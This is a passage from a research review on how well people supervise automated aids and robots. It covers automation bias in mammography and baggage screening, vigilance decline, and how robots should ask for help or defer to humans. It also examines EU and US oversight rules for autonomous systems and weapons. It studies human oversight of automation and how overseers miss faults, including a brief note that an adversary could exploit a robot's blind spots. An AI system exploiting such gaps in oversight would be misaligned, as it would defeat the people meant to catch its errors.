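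Participants also agreed much more often with the reliable software, but this is weak evidence that they depended on it, because some of the difference would occur even if they ignored the recommendations. Someone who did so and chose correctly between two answers 80% of the time would agree with the reliable software on 72% of images and with the unreliable software on 56%, because the reliable software is right more often.

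The result also does not rule out complacency. Even the better software was wrong on more than one image in eight, so participants were often reminded that it made errors. They also had to respond to every image. A guard whose robot misses one person every 20 hours gets no such reminders, and has no prompt to look when the robot reports nothing.

### What people miss when an AI says nothing

The clearest recent evidence about silent failures comes from breast cancer screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The 60 cases in the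 analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false prompts.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. With the AI, they also looked around these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. When the AI gave false prompts, readers were more often correct with it than without it, with a median specificity of 39% compared with 21%. They evidently did not accept every prompt, but many took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that there was no cancer.

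The sample is small, the AI session always came second, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. The test set also contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic. This makes the drop more striking in one respect, because the readers lost nearly half of their detections even though the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. They may have formed their expectations of the tool before the study.

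*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used a larger set of images and found a more favourable overall result. Radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were better at telling the two groups apart with AI, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* adds that with AI they looked at a smaller area of the breast but took about as long, 31 seconds compared with 29. According to RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published the study, the AI helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. The two studies are compatible, because looking mainly where the AI points helps radiologists find a cancer there but makes them more likely to miss one elsewhere.

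### When the alarm points to the wrong thing

An aid can also mislead by marking a harmless object while a real target is nearby. To study this, Huegli and colleagues analyzed data from 99 professional airport screeners. Each screener judged 534 realistic X-ray images of cabin bags, 24% of which contained a bomb, gun or knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around suspected bombs. It marked 75% of the bombs and produced 32 false alarms.

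The groups differed only in where the detector's wrong alarms appeared. One group saw them on harmless bags. Another saw them on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but the frame surrounded a different object. A third group saw both kinds. Screeners missed more knives when the detector framed the wrong object in a bag with a weapon, even though the alarm had drawn attention to the right bag. They probably examined the framed object, correctly decided it was not a bomb, and cleared the whole bag.

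Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also found that people searching mammograms missed more cancers when a prompt appeared in the wrong place. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reported that sensitivity (d′) was highest with correct prompts, lower with no prompt and lowest with incorrect ones. Similarly, a guard busy confirming that a flagged man is carrying only an umbrella may overlook an armed woman beside him. An enemy who knew what triggered the robot's alerts could create this distraction deliberately.

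### Does the team beat the robot?

People often do worse with an aid than the aid would do alone. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face. An algorithm's advice improved their accuracy, but on average they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone, because they overruled some of its correct decisions and accepted some of its errors. Those who said they trusted the algorithm gained more from it but also seemed to accept more of its errors. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* likewise describes people giving the advice some weight but seldom the right amount. It recommends pairing a person with an aid only when each has abilities the other lacks.

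An aid may add little for someone who is already skilled. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, novices performed better with a diagnostic aid but certified screeners did not, although the difference between the two groups' gains was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Practice can matter as much as the aid. Participants in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* were 70% accurate in their first block without automated target recognition and 84% in their second, compared with 81% or 82% when they had the automation. Comparing the aided blocks with only the first unaided block would have made the automation seem responsible for the improvement.

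In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had eighteen graduate students look for weapons and blades in baggage images with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. When the aid gave simple "danger" or "safe" messages, the combined d′ of student and aid was 70% higher than the aid's own at the lowest reliability, 41% higher at the middle one and only 11% higher at the highest.

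Even an ideal team would gain less from the person when the aid is better, so the shrinking gain does not by itself show growing complacency. If two detectors make independent errors and the team weighs their evidence ideally, the joint d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. To raise the weakest aid's d′ by 70%, a person would need a d′ of about 1.4. The same person would ideally raise the middle aid's d′ by 32% and the best aid's by 15%, close to what Zhou found.

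When the 90% reliable aid also gave graded messages such as "warning" and "possible safe", the combined d′ was 1.87, below the aid's own 2.56. These participants would have done better to copy the aid. The result needs repeating because there were only six people at each reliability level. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which is the same failure this result shows.

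### Are rare failures harder to catch?

As a robot improves, each target it still misses probably becomes harder for the guard to catch, partly because such targets are rarer. In the example, about one in 1,800 passers-by is armed, but only about one in 36,000 of those the robot has not flagged. An ideal watcher who had the guard's sensitivity and considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad would catch 22% of armed people without the robot, but only 4% of those the robot had missed. This drop occurs without any complacency, because rarer targets call for a stricter criterion.

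The remaining misses are also likely to be the difficult ones, and people rely more on automation when a task is difficult. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sought more help on hard tasks and the aid influenced them more. Complacency would add to both effects. But none of these experiments tested an aid that rarely failed and counted how many of its failures people caught, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

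How closely people check depends on the information they have, as well as on reliability. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked people to supervise a convoy while a software agent suggested new routes, some of them bad. When participants knew only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding information that left room for doubt made complacency worse. When they also had information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons made little difference.

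A team does not necessarily miss more people when the robot's failures are harder for the guard to catch. Suppose the guard relays every alarm and notices 80% of the people whom a 95% robot misses. The team then misses 1%. If a better robot catches 98%, the team would still miss 1% if the guard noticed only half of the people the robot missed. With a robot that catches 99%, the team would miss 1% even if the guard only relayed alarms. A drop from 71% to 39% in the share the guard notices, like the drop in the mammography study, would raise the team's misses with the 95% robot from about 1.5% to 3%, still far below the 20% the guard would miss alone.

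These averages hold only while the robot faces the kinds of target it was tested on. If an enemy discovers that the robot never recognises a rifle in a pushchair and starts bringing rifles in that way, the team will stop only those that the guard notices without a prompt. A guard who still catches 80% unaided would let one in five through, while one who has learned to wait for the alarm might let nearly all of them through, even after months in which the team's record was excellent.

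## Ways to keep a watcher detecting

A team with a good robot still needs a guard who searches without being prompted, but guards tire, look elsewhere or become reluctant to report targets. Breaks and companions mainly help with attention, while feedback and artificial targets mainly change the guard's criterion for reporting. A robot can also demand less of the guard if its messages are better selected. Monitoring devices might reveal a lapse in time for someone else to take over, but they do not prevent lapses.

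### Breaks and shorter turns

The US Army tested many remedies early. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments at Fort Bliss with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, four a second. When a lamp failed to light, the trainee had to press a button. Even at the highest target rate, 24 an hour, this happened only once in every 600 turns.

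Bergum and Lehr compared 90 minutes of continuous watching with three half-hour spells separated by ten-minute breaks outside the booth. Detection stayed high and nearly constant with breaks but fell without them (p < 0.01). A second experiment, with only six targets an hour, gave the same result. Each group had 20 people. They report only correct detections, so it is unclear whether the breaks preserved sensitivity or kept the criterion from becoming stricter.

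A break helps the watch only if someone else takes over. Suppose a guard spots 90% of armed people when rested and takes ten minutes off after every 30. Without a relief guard, nobody watches the street for a quarter of the time, and the guard spots 68% of the armed people who pass. A tired guard who stayed and spotted 80% would do better. Keeping three posts covered on this schedule takes four people.

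European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer turns at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 kept to the usual limit. The hit rate in the longer sessions declined only when screeners had many bags to inspect per minute. (One published coefficient has the opposite sign, but the abstract and the text both describe a decline under high load.)

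Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the results for the 50th minute come only from people who still felt able to continue. The results therefore do not show that most people can screen well for an hour. CASRA (2023), a security research organisation chaired by Schwaninger, concludes that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seem feasible if officers can stop early.

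Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates it did not change. A commander might therefore shorten turns when the street is busy. Long turns may still be unsafe when it is quiet, because a guard may see no threat all day, while airport screeners regularly see artificial ones.

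Detection declines slightly even within turns of about 20 minutes. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 images inspected by 1,482 screeners. Their estimates imply that a hit rate starting at 90% would fall by about one percentage point over a turn, and slightly more under high load. Working in a quiet room instead of at the noisy checkpoint improved detection by a similar amount.

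Airport screeners rotate between checking X-ray images, searching bags and helping passengers. Neither airport study compared changing tasks with resting, so rotation may be less effective than a break. Breaks can also be worthwhile for screeners' wellbeing. In an earlier laboratory test that Buser and colleagues describe, screeners who worked for an hour without a break reported more distress than those who had breaks.

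### A second watcher, or a visiting colonel

Bergum and Lehr also put two people in a booth. When partners could tell each other about lamp failures and the researchers scored them as a team, detection stayed high for 90 minutes, while people working alone got worse after the first half hour. Some of this advantage arises because a pair misses a target only if both partners miss it. When partners could talk about anything except the failures and received separate scores, they did not reliably outperform people working alone.

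The evidence for the team score may also be weaker than it looks. The report lists 14 people in this condition, or seven pairs, but its statistical analysis includes 14 scores. If the researchers counted each pair twice, the published p-value is too small.

Partners tended to perform at similar levels even when they could not share targets. The correlations between their scores were 0.71 and 0.77 in two experiments with ten pairs each. An alert partner may help the other stay alert, and a bored one may make the other less alert. This similarity makes a second watcher less valuable. Suppose partners miss targets independently of each other. If everyone misses 20% of targets, pairs miss 4%. If half of the pairs contain two people who each miss 10%, and the other half two people who each miss 30%, pairs miss 5% on average.

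A second person could also read the robot's messages and answer its questions while the first watches the street. Neither would have to attend to both displays at once, but only one person would be watching the street whenever the robot needed attention. None of the Army experiments included a second task of this kind.

Supervision had a larger effect than breaks. A lieutenant colonel or master sergeant visited each supervised trainee about four times during a 135-minute watch and pointed out missed targets. By the final period, the detection rate was about 46 percentage points higher for supervised trainees than for unsupervised ones. It made no reliable difference which man visited. Bergum and Lehr attribute the improvement to motivation, but the visits also provided company, a change of scene and feedback.

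This result may be hard to reproduce at a guard post. The Army researchers knew when each lamp would fail and timed the supervisor's visits to include at least one failure. An officer visiting a roof could point out a missed weapon only if he saw it himself. The trainees were also inexperienced and their task had no consequences, so their motivation may have had more room to rise than that of a guard protecting colleagues.

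A final experiment combined the most effective remedies over 150 minutes. Supervised pairs without breaks had the highest average, but the four combinations did not differ significantly. Breaks helped supervised pairs little, partly because the partners took them at different times, which left one person watching alone for much of the session.

### Feedback, rewards and artificial targets

Feedback could help a watcher correct a criterion that is too strict. In another of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, a green light followed each hit and a red light each miss. One group received this feedback for every target, another for half of them, and a third for none. Groups that received more feedback detected more targets, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the visual search experiments, accurate feedback made people miss more of the rare targets. Accurate feedback is also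 hard to provide on a street.

Rewards are easier to arrange, but they have side effects. Bergum and Lehr paid trainees 20 cents for each hit and deducted 20 cents for each miss. The trainees detected more targets than an unpaid group for the first 20 minutes of an hour-long watch, but not afterwards. In a later session without payment, they started at the same level as the unpaid group and then did significantly worse. Trainees lost no money for false alarms, so even the early improvement could have come from pressing the button more readily.

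Airports use software that adds X-ray images of weapons or bombs to pictures of randomly selected passenger bags, a method called *threat image projection*. Screeners therefore see threats more often than real passengers bring them, and the software notifies them when they find or miss an artificial one.

In theory, adding artificial targets should change the watcher's criterion more than their sensitivity. If it raises the share of targets from 0.1% to 5%, the ideal watcher described earlier catches 79% of targets instead of 35%. With two passers-by a minute, that watcher also raises a false alarm every hour and a half instead of every 90 hours. The commander will want this change if a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary search.

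Artificial targets could also raise d′ by preventing lapses or by teaching people what weapons look like. The airport data cannot show whether they do. Latscha and colleagues had no false-alarm rates, and Buser and colleagues knew how many bags screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless. Neither study compared screeners with and without artificial threats.

Artificial targets probably have to look like real ones to improve detection. Bergum and Lehr had trainees watch for lamp failures and added lights and tones that the trainees could easily tell from the failures and had to respond to separately. Detection of the failures did not improve and was slightly worse on average. Bergum and Lehr compare the added signals to a second task. They cite earlier work in which artificial signals did improve detection when people could not tell them from real ones, and point out that adding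 such signals is the same as increasing the target rate.

Practising with frequent targets beforehand may not be enough. In another experiment, 80 trainees watched for two 45-minute sessions, with a rest between them and a different target rate in each. Starting with 24 targets an hour did not reliably help when the rate then fell to six. Artificial targets may therefore need to continue throughout the watch.

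The same experiment suggests that making targets easier to see improves detection. Some trainees watched a meter whose pointer swung clearly to one side when a target occurred, instead of the ring of lamps. They detected 94.9% of targets, compared with 82.2% for those watching the lamps. At a guard post, better lighting or a longer view of each passer-by might likewise improve detection more than trying to motivate the guard.

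Artificial targets are harder to arrange on a street than in an X-ray image. Actors with dummy weapons could get shot. Software could add fake weapons to a camera feed, but this would help only guards who watch the street on a screen. Those guards would need to learn immediately that the weapons were fake.

### A robot that learns when to ask

A robot can reduce the harm its questions do by asking fewer of them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to request help only when a person was likely to improve its progress. The software learned from 134 simulated exploration missions to estimate the value of asking for help and of continuing alone, using the robot's recent movements, the area it had explored and a map of nearby obstacles. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make by itself and how useful a person's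 help would be.

Twenty people then supervised a real robot exploring outdoors. They placed waypoints on a map when they thought it needed help, while also checking whether it had correctly labelled objects in its camera images. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, one with each version of the robot. One version never asked for help. Another asked according to fixed rules, such as when it had barely moved for 12 seconds. The third used what it had learned to decide when to ask.

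| | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area explored (m²)** | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| **Requests per session** | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| **Requests that led to help and progress** | – | 47% | 63% |
| **Workload (0–100)** | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned requests, the robot explored more, interrupted less and reduced people's workload. Workload was highest with the robot that never asked for anything, because participants had to keep checking whether it was stuck. Several participants said requests were most useful while they were busy with the images. A silent robot may therefore distract a guard more than one that reliably asks for help when needed.

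Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurately participants checked the images, which is the main limitation in applying their results to a guard. Fewer requests should leave more time for the other task, but the experiment does not show that people did it better. If each request took a guard's eyes off the street for four seconds, cutting requests from 17 to 10.7 in a ten-minute session would reduce the time spent looking away from 68 seconds to 43. This reduction would matter most if the requests came while people were crossing the street.

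The robot contacted its supervisor when it needed help, without measuring whether that person was busy. A robot at a cordon could hold a routine question until a camera showed an empty street, but urgent questions could not wait. The guard would also need some sign that the robot was working normally, because silence could mean either that it was fine or that it was holding a question. A simpler way to match messages to the guard's capacity is to let the guard request reports, and the soldiers on patrol did request fewer when their street was busiest.

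### Dividing decisions by load

When a robot classifies many people or objects, it can also decide which ones to refer to a person. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) base this choice on how the person's accuracy changes with the number of decisions they have to make. Their participants used a decision tree to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or harmless. Someone who followed the tree correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly report 4.6% of harmless ones.

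In preliminary tests, each decision took about 9 to 15 seconds, so the researchers modelled a person who needs 12 seconds and can make ten decisions in two minutes. In the experiment, the computer randomly labelled any objects left undecided. A guard would fail to report the people he had no time to examine. The table applies the 12-second assumption to both cases.

| Sent in two minutes | Examined | Hits, rest guessed | False alarms, rest guessed | Hits, rest unreported | False alarms, rest unreported |
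|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10 | 87% | 4.6% | 87% | 4.6% |
| **15** | 10 | 75% | 20% | 58% | 3.1% |
| **20** | 10 | 69% | 27% | 44% | 2.3% |
| **30** | 10 | 62% | 35% | 29% | 1.5% |

The guard judges each examined person equally well in every row. But if 20 people pass and the guard examines only ten, the calculated d′ falls from 2.8 to 1.8 and c rises from 0.3 to 1.1. An analyst might then recommend a break or more encouragement, when the guard needs fewer people to examine. A guard who takes 12 seconds per person can examine everyone when two people pass each minute, but only half of them when ten pass.

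Kaza and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 12 and that of a false alarm at 8. If p is the machine's estimate of the probability that an object is hostile, and H and FA are the person's hit and false-alarm rates when given w objects, the expected benefit of referring the object is:

R = min[12p, 8(1 − p)] − {12p[1 − H(w)] + 8(1 − p)FA(w)}

The first term is the expected loss if the machine makes the better choice itself, and the second is the expected loss if the person decides. For each possible load w, the machine adds up the w largest benefits, then chooses the load with the highest total.

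When a person has time to examine every object, referring one with a 40% chance of being hostile has a benefit of about 4.0. At 95%, the benefit is −1.1, because the machine's classification is already nearly certain and the person might make a mistake. The policy therefore refers doubtful cases. Under the 12-second model, an eleventh referral cannot help, because it replaces the machine's classification with the person's guess.

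Fourteen people tried this policy and a simpler one that always referred seven randomly chosen objects. Choosing which objects to refer led to a lower total penalty for errors (p < 0.001), and the number referred rarely exceeded nine. In computer simulations with somewhat different assumptions, choosing reduced penalties by at least 15%. A version that chose which objects to refer but always referred the same number did almost as well. That version could suit a guard who works better at a steady pace.

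The policy depends on knowing how fast people work. Kaza and colleagues estimated hit and false-alarm rates from only 18 of 28 participants, because the other ten had completed less than 55% of their tasks. A robot that used those estimates would overload slower guards. The objects also stayed on the screen while participants worked, whereas a passer-by may leave before the guard is free. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) proposes a related system that tells the operator how long to spend on each item. It weighs the accuracy gained from a longer look against the delay to the rest of the queue.

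Referral should also reduce the problem of rare targets, because armed people will make up a much larger share of the doubtful cases than of the whole crowd. But a guard who looks only at referred cases will not see armed people whom the robot classifies as harmless with high confidence.

### Detecting lapses from the eyes and the brain

An eye tracker can show whether a guard is looking at the street or the robot's display, but it is less useful for showing whether the guard is paying attention. In the earlier search experiment with still pictures, people had looked directly at the target in about a quarter of their misses. An alarm based only on where someone looks could not have prevented those. The mammogram readers who missed many more cancers with AI looked around the images only slightly less. Neither experiment tested an eye-tracking alarm, so they don't show how accurate one would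 be at a guard post.

Brain recordings might reveal lapses that gaze does not. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) used EEG to calculate a vigilance index, first for 13 students and then for professional air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator. The index distinguished high from low vigilance with up to 84% accuracy in ten controllers. A version with only two electrodes was slightly less accurate.

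The researchers trained the index to distinguish the first five minutes of a 15-minute session, when they assumed vigilance was high, from the last five, when they assumed it was low. The 84% figure therefore does not mean that the index predicted 84% of missed problems. The researchers also asked the controllers questions only during the first five minutes. The index may therefore partly reflect answering questions or the passage of time. In the student experiment, where the researchers could compare the index with behaviour, its correlation with reaction time was only −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

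Most alarms from a monitor that detected lapses with 84% accuracy could be false. Suppose it checks a guard every minute and the guard is inattentive for three minutes in an hour. If it is right 84% of the time whether or not the guard is attentive, it will detect two or three of the inattentive minutes and raise about nine false alarms. A supervisor could respond to each alarm with a telephone call, which restored detection in Mackworth's experiments, but 11 or 12 calls an hour would distract the guard.

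The controllers also had to limit their head movements because muscle activity interferes with the recording, but a guard has to turn and look around. In one scenario, the computer gave controllers more manual work when another EEG measure suggested that their vigilance was low. The index still fell significantly by the end, so this response did not fully prevent the decline.

### Choosing and training watchers

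Differences between people may matter more than the length of a turn. In Buser and colleagues' study, time on task, workload, time of day and the date together explained 1.8% of the variation in hits, while differences between screeners explained 9.9%. Latscha and colleagues also found that time, workload and surroundings had small effects compared with the differences between people. Selecting better watchers could therefore improve detection more than adjusting their schedules, if an organisation can identify them.

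Selecting watchers by their hit rates on artificial targets favours people who report readily as well as people with good sensitivity. Hit rates are also imprecise when each person sees few targets. Latscha and colleagues note that airports usually evaluate screeners who have seen at least 20 artificial threats in six months. With 20 targets, someone whose true hit rate is 90% could easily score 80% by bad luck. Screeners in the longer sessions of the four-month test saw 287 on average, which reduces the standard error of the hit rate from about seven percentage points to two.

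If guards also supervise a robot, experience seems to help them decide when to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and could intervene once in each. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see whether the intervention had helped. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced people. The robot explored reliably more than it did alone after help from people with intermediate or high experience, but not after help from novices.

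Confidence was a poor indicator of ability. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 and experienced operators at 6.8, while the intermediate group rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 people answered this question, and the experienced group had only five members. The analysis also treats 108 interventions by 27 people as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

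Some mistakes were hard to notice even for experienced participants. In one tunnel, the robot kept moving but chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it, and the robot performed better alone than with human help. Training might therefore include robots that recover without help and robots that keep moving while making a mistake. The study did not test such training, and its participants did not also have to watch a street. Jiang and colleagues suggest adapting the robot to its operator instead of trying to make everyone behave like an expert, for example by giving novices clearer requests for help and interrupting experts less.

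## What this means for human oversight of autonomous systems

Finding and training good watchers matters most when a law or military policy relies on someone to notice that an autonomous system is going wrong. The main European and American rules require that person to have information, training and a way to intervene, but they do not specify what share of faults the person must catch.

### What the rules ask of the human

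Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include many used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

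These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the Act's first substantive amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army's robot at a cordon.

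The duty to detect anomalies depends on noticing faults that may be rare. In practice, so do the powers to reverse an output and to stop the system, because people don't reverse decisions they believe are right. An overseer can be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine too much, and still not know which of its outputs are wrong. Mackworth found that detection declined even when people were urged to be especially attentive, so there is little reason to expect much from a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation that uses the system usually sets the length of shifts and the overseer's other tasks.

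The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule reduces wrong matches but does not help find people the system failed to match. A second reviewer, like a second watcher, helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

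The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in US weapons. It calls an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised". Operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which they can do only if they notice the problem in time. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that training, interfaces and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The directive does not specify how to measure this.

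Some operator-supervised weapons do not need this approval, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". During these attacks, a supervisor has the least time and the most to watch. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, but there can be people inside that equipment. In 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

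The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", remains open to interpretation. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 revision left the phrase unchanged, and Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the revision missed an opportunity to clarify it. The directive may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon in June to update it within 90 days and review it every year.

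NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes military targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. It contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the directive does not guarantee this, since it allows autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input.

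Congress may add its own requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and adequate monitoring data. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually show how often operators catch a fault. The House version is less specific, and the Senate provisions may not become law.

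International talks have yet to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. The main forum is a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group is tasked with formulating elements of a possible agreement, and the treaty's members are due to hold a review conference in November 2026. Because the group works by consensus, a single state can block a text. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban. The group's 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American phrase, this does not specify how much a supervisor must notice.

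### Five questions about an overseer

A person's ability to meet such a duty depends on how rare and how visible the fault is, how long they have to correct it, what else they must do, and whether they can stop the system. The cordon experiments did not count how many of the robot's faults people caught, so applying their results to an overseer is an inference, and it is better supported for some of these factors than for others.

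People probably miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, as they do with weapons. An overseer who sees hundreds of correct actions has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

The inference is weakest for visibility, because a machine's fault can look just like its normal operation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Watching the light more closely would not have helped, since the operators needed an indicator connected to the valve itself or had to work out the problem from other readings.

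The time available to respond limits what a supervisor can do, however good their eyesight or motivation. The supervisors of simulated vehicles described earlier could be distracted for much of a session and still do well, partly because their targets were still there when they looked back. A person who supervises a weapon or a moving vehicle may have only a few seconds to respond.

Other work takes up some of an overseer's time. Lakhmani's participants missed somewhat more events when the robot asked them questions. An overseer who also has to guard a street, fill in a log or answer a radio will probably catch fewer faults, but nobody can predict how many fewer from that experiment.

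The overseer needs a control that works, permission to use it and a safe state for the system to enter. A robot in a corridor can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates another hazard. If an organisation reprimands people for needless stops and seldom learns of missed faults, its overseers will probably want more evidence before they act.

### Approving an action and vetoing one

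Suppose the robot searching the house decides to force a door 200 times over an eight-hour shift, and one of those decisions is wrong because a family is behind the door. The guard looking at the robot's picture recognises the danger 80% of the time and needs two seconds to do so.

A guard who can only veto the robot's actions has to look at its display at the right moment. Suppose the guard glances at the display for two seconds every 20 seconds, watches the street the rest of the time, and needs another second to press the stop button. To stop the robot from breaking the door, the guard must begin a glance at least three seconds beforehand. The table counts only the first glance after the danger becomes visible.

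| Time from visible danger to harm | Chance that a glance comes in time | Chance that the guard prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **5 seconds** | 10% | 8% |
| **10 seconds** | 35% | 28% |
| **20 seconds** | 85% | 68% |
| **30 seconds** | 100% | 80% |

The guard's eyesight, training and willingness to intervene are the same in every row. At five seconds, perfect recognition would raise the chance of preventing the harm only from 8% to 10%. Making the robot announce its intention and wait another 15 seconds would raise the chance to 68%.

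A guard who must approve the action gets a prompt and can respond for as long as the robot waits, so the chance of preventing the harm is 80% whatever the guard was doing beforehand. Approval also takes less attention than using a veto reliably, even though a veto usually requires no action. If each of the 200 requests takes four seconds, the guard looks away from the street for less than two minutes an hour, compared with six minutes for a guard with a veto who glances at the display every 20 seconds.

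The 80% may not last, though, because a guard who approved every request without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. Even the ideal watcher described earlier, who treats both kinds of error as equally bad, would catch only about 53% of faults at this fault rate. A prompt does not ensure a good answer either, since the soldiers on the simulated patrol and the students in the later cordon experiment often answered the robot's questions wrongly. But they had little stake in the answers, so a guard who knew that a family might be hurt could do better.

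Small design choices can turn a requirement for the guard's approval into only a chance to veto. If the robot treats ten seconds of silence as consent, it can act while the guard is looking at the street and has approved nothing. By contrast, the directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or seek further input from an operator. This rule helps when the weapon can detect that something is wrong, but not when it misidentifies a target and continues as planned.

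### Supervised driving as a test

Partly automated cars provide a more direct test of human oversight than watching a street for gunmen. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over if the automation fails, so the driver has a veto. The driver keeps the same kind of watch as the guard, but researchers have measured whether drivers notice dangers that the automation might not handle.

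In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. Their detection rate fell sharply and their responses slowed as the drive went on. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful, although they did not have to steer. In a follow-up published the next year, people detected hazards less well when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding, which favours the view that watching is hard work rather than merely dull.

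A later experiment by the same researchers, *Driver Vigilance Decrement Is More Severe During Automated Driving Than Manual Driving* (2024), found that detection declined more steeply for people who supervised the car than for people who drove it. Manual drivers also become less attentive over a long drive, but the difference suggests that the length of the drive does not fully explain the decline under automation. This supports Warm's claim that turning an operator into a monitor makes the decline worse. However, to measure a decline within 40 minutes, the researchers had to stage far more hazards than most drivers meet, so these experiments cannot show how well someone catches a failure that happens once in several months.

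A person supervising an autonomous system may see a hazard and still fail to act in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. At the end, the car approached an obstacle it would not avoid, either a bag of rubbish or another car. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 people (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers attribute this to what the drivers expected the car to do.

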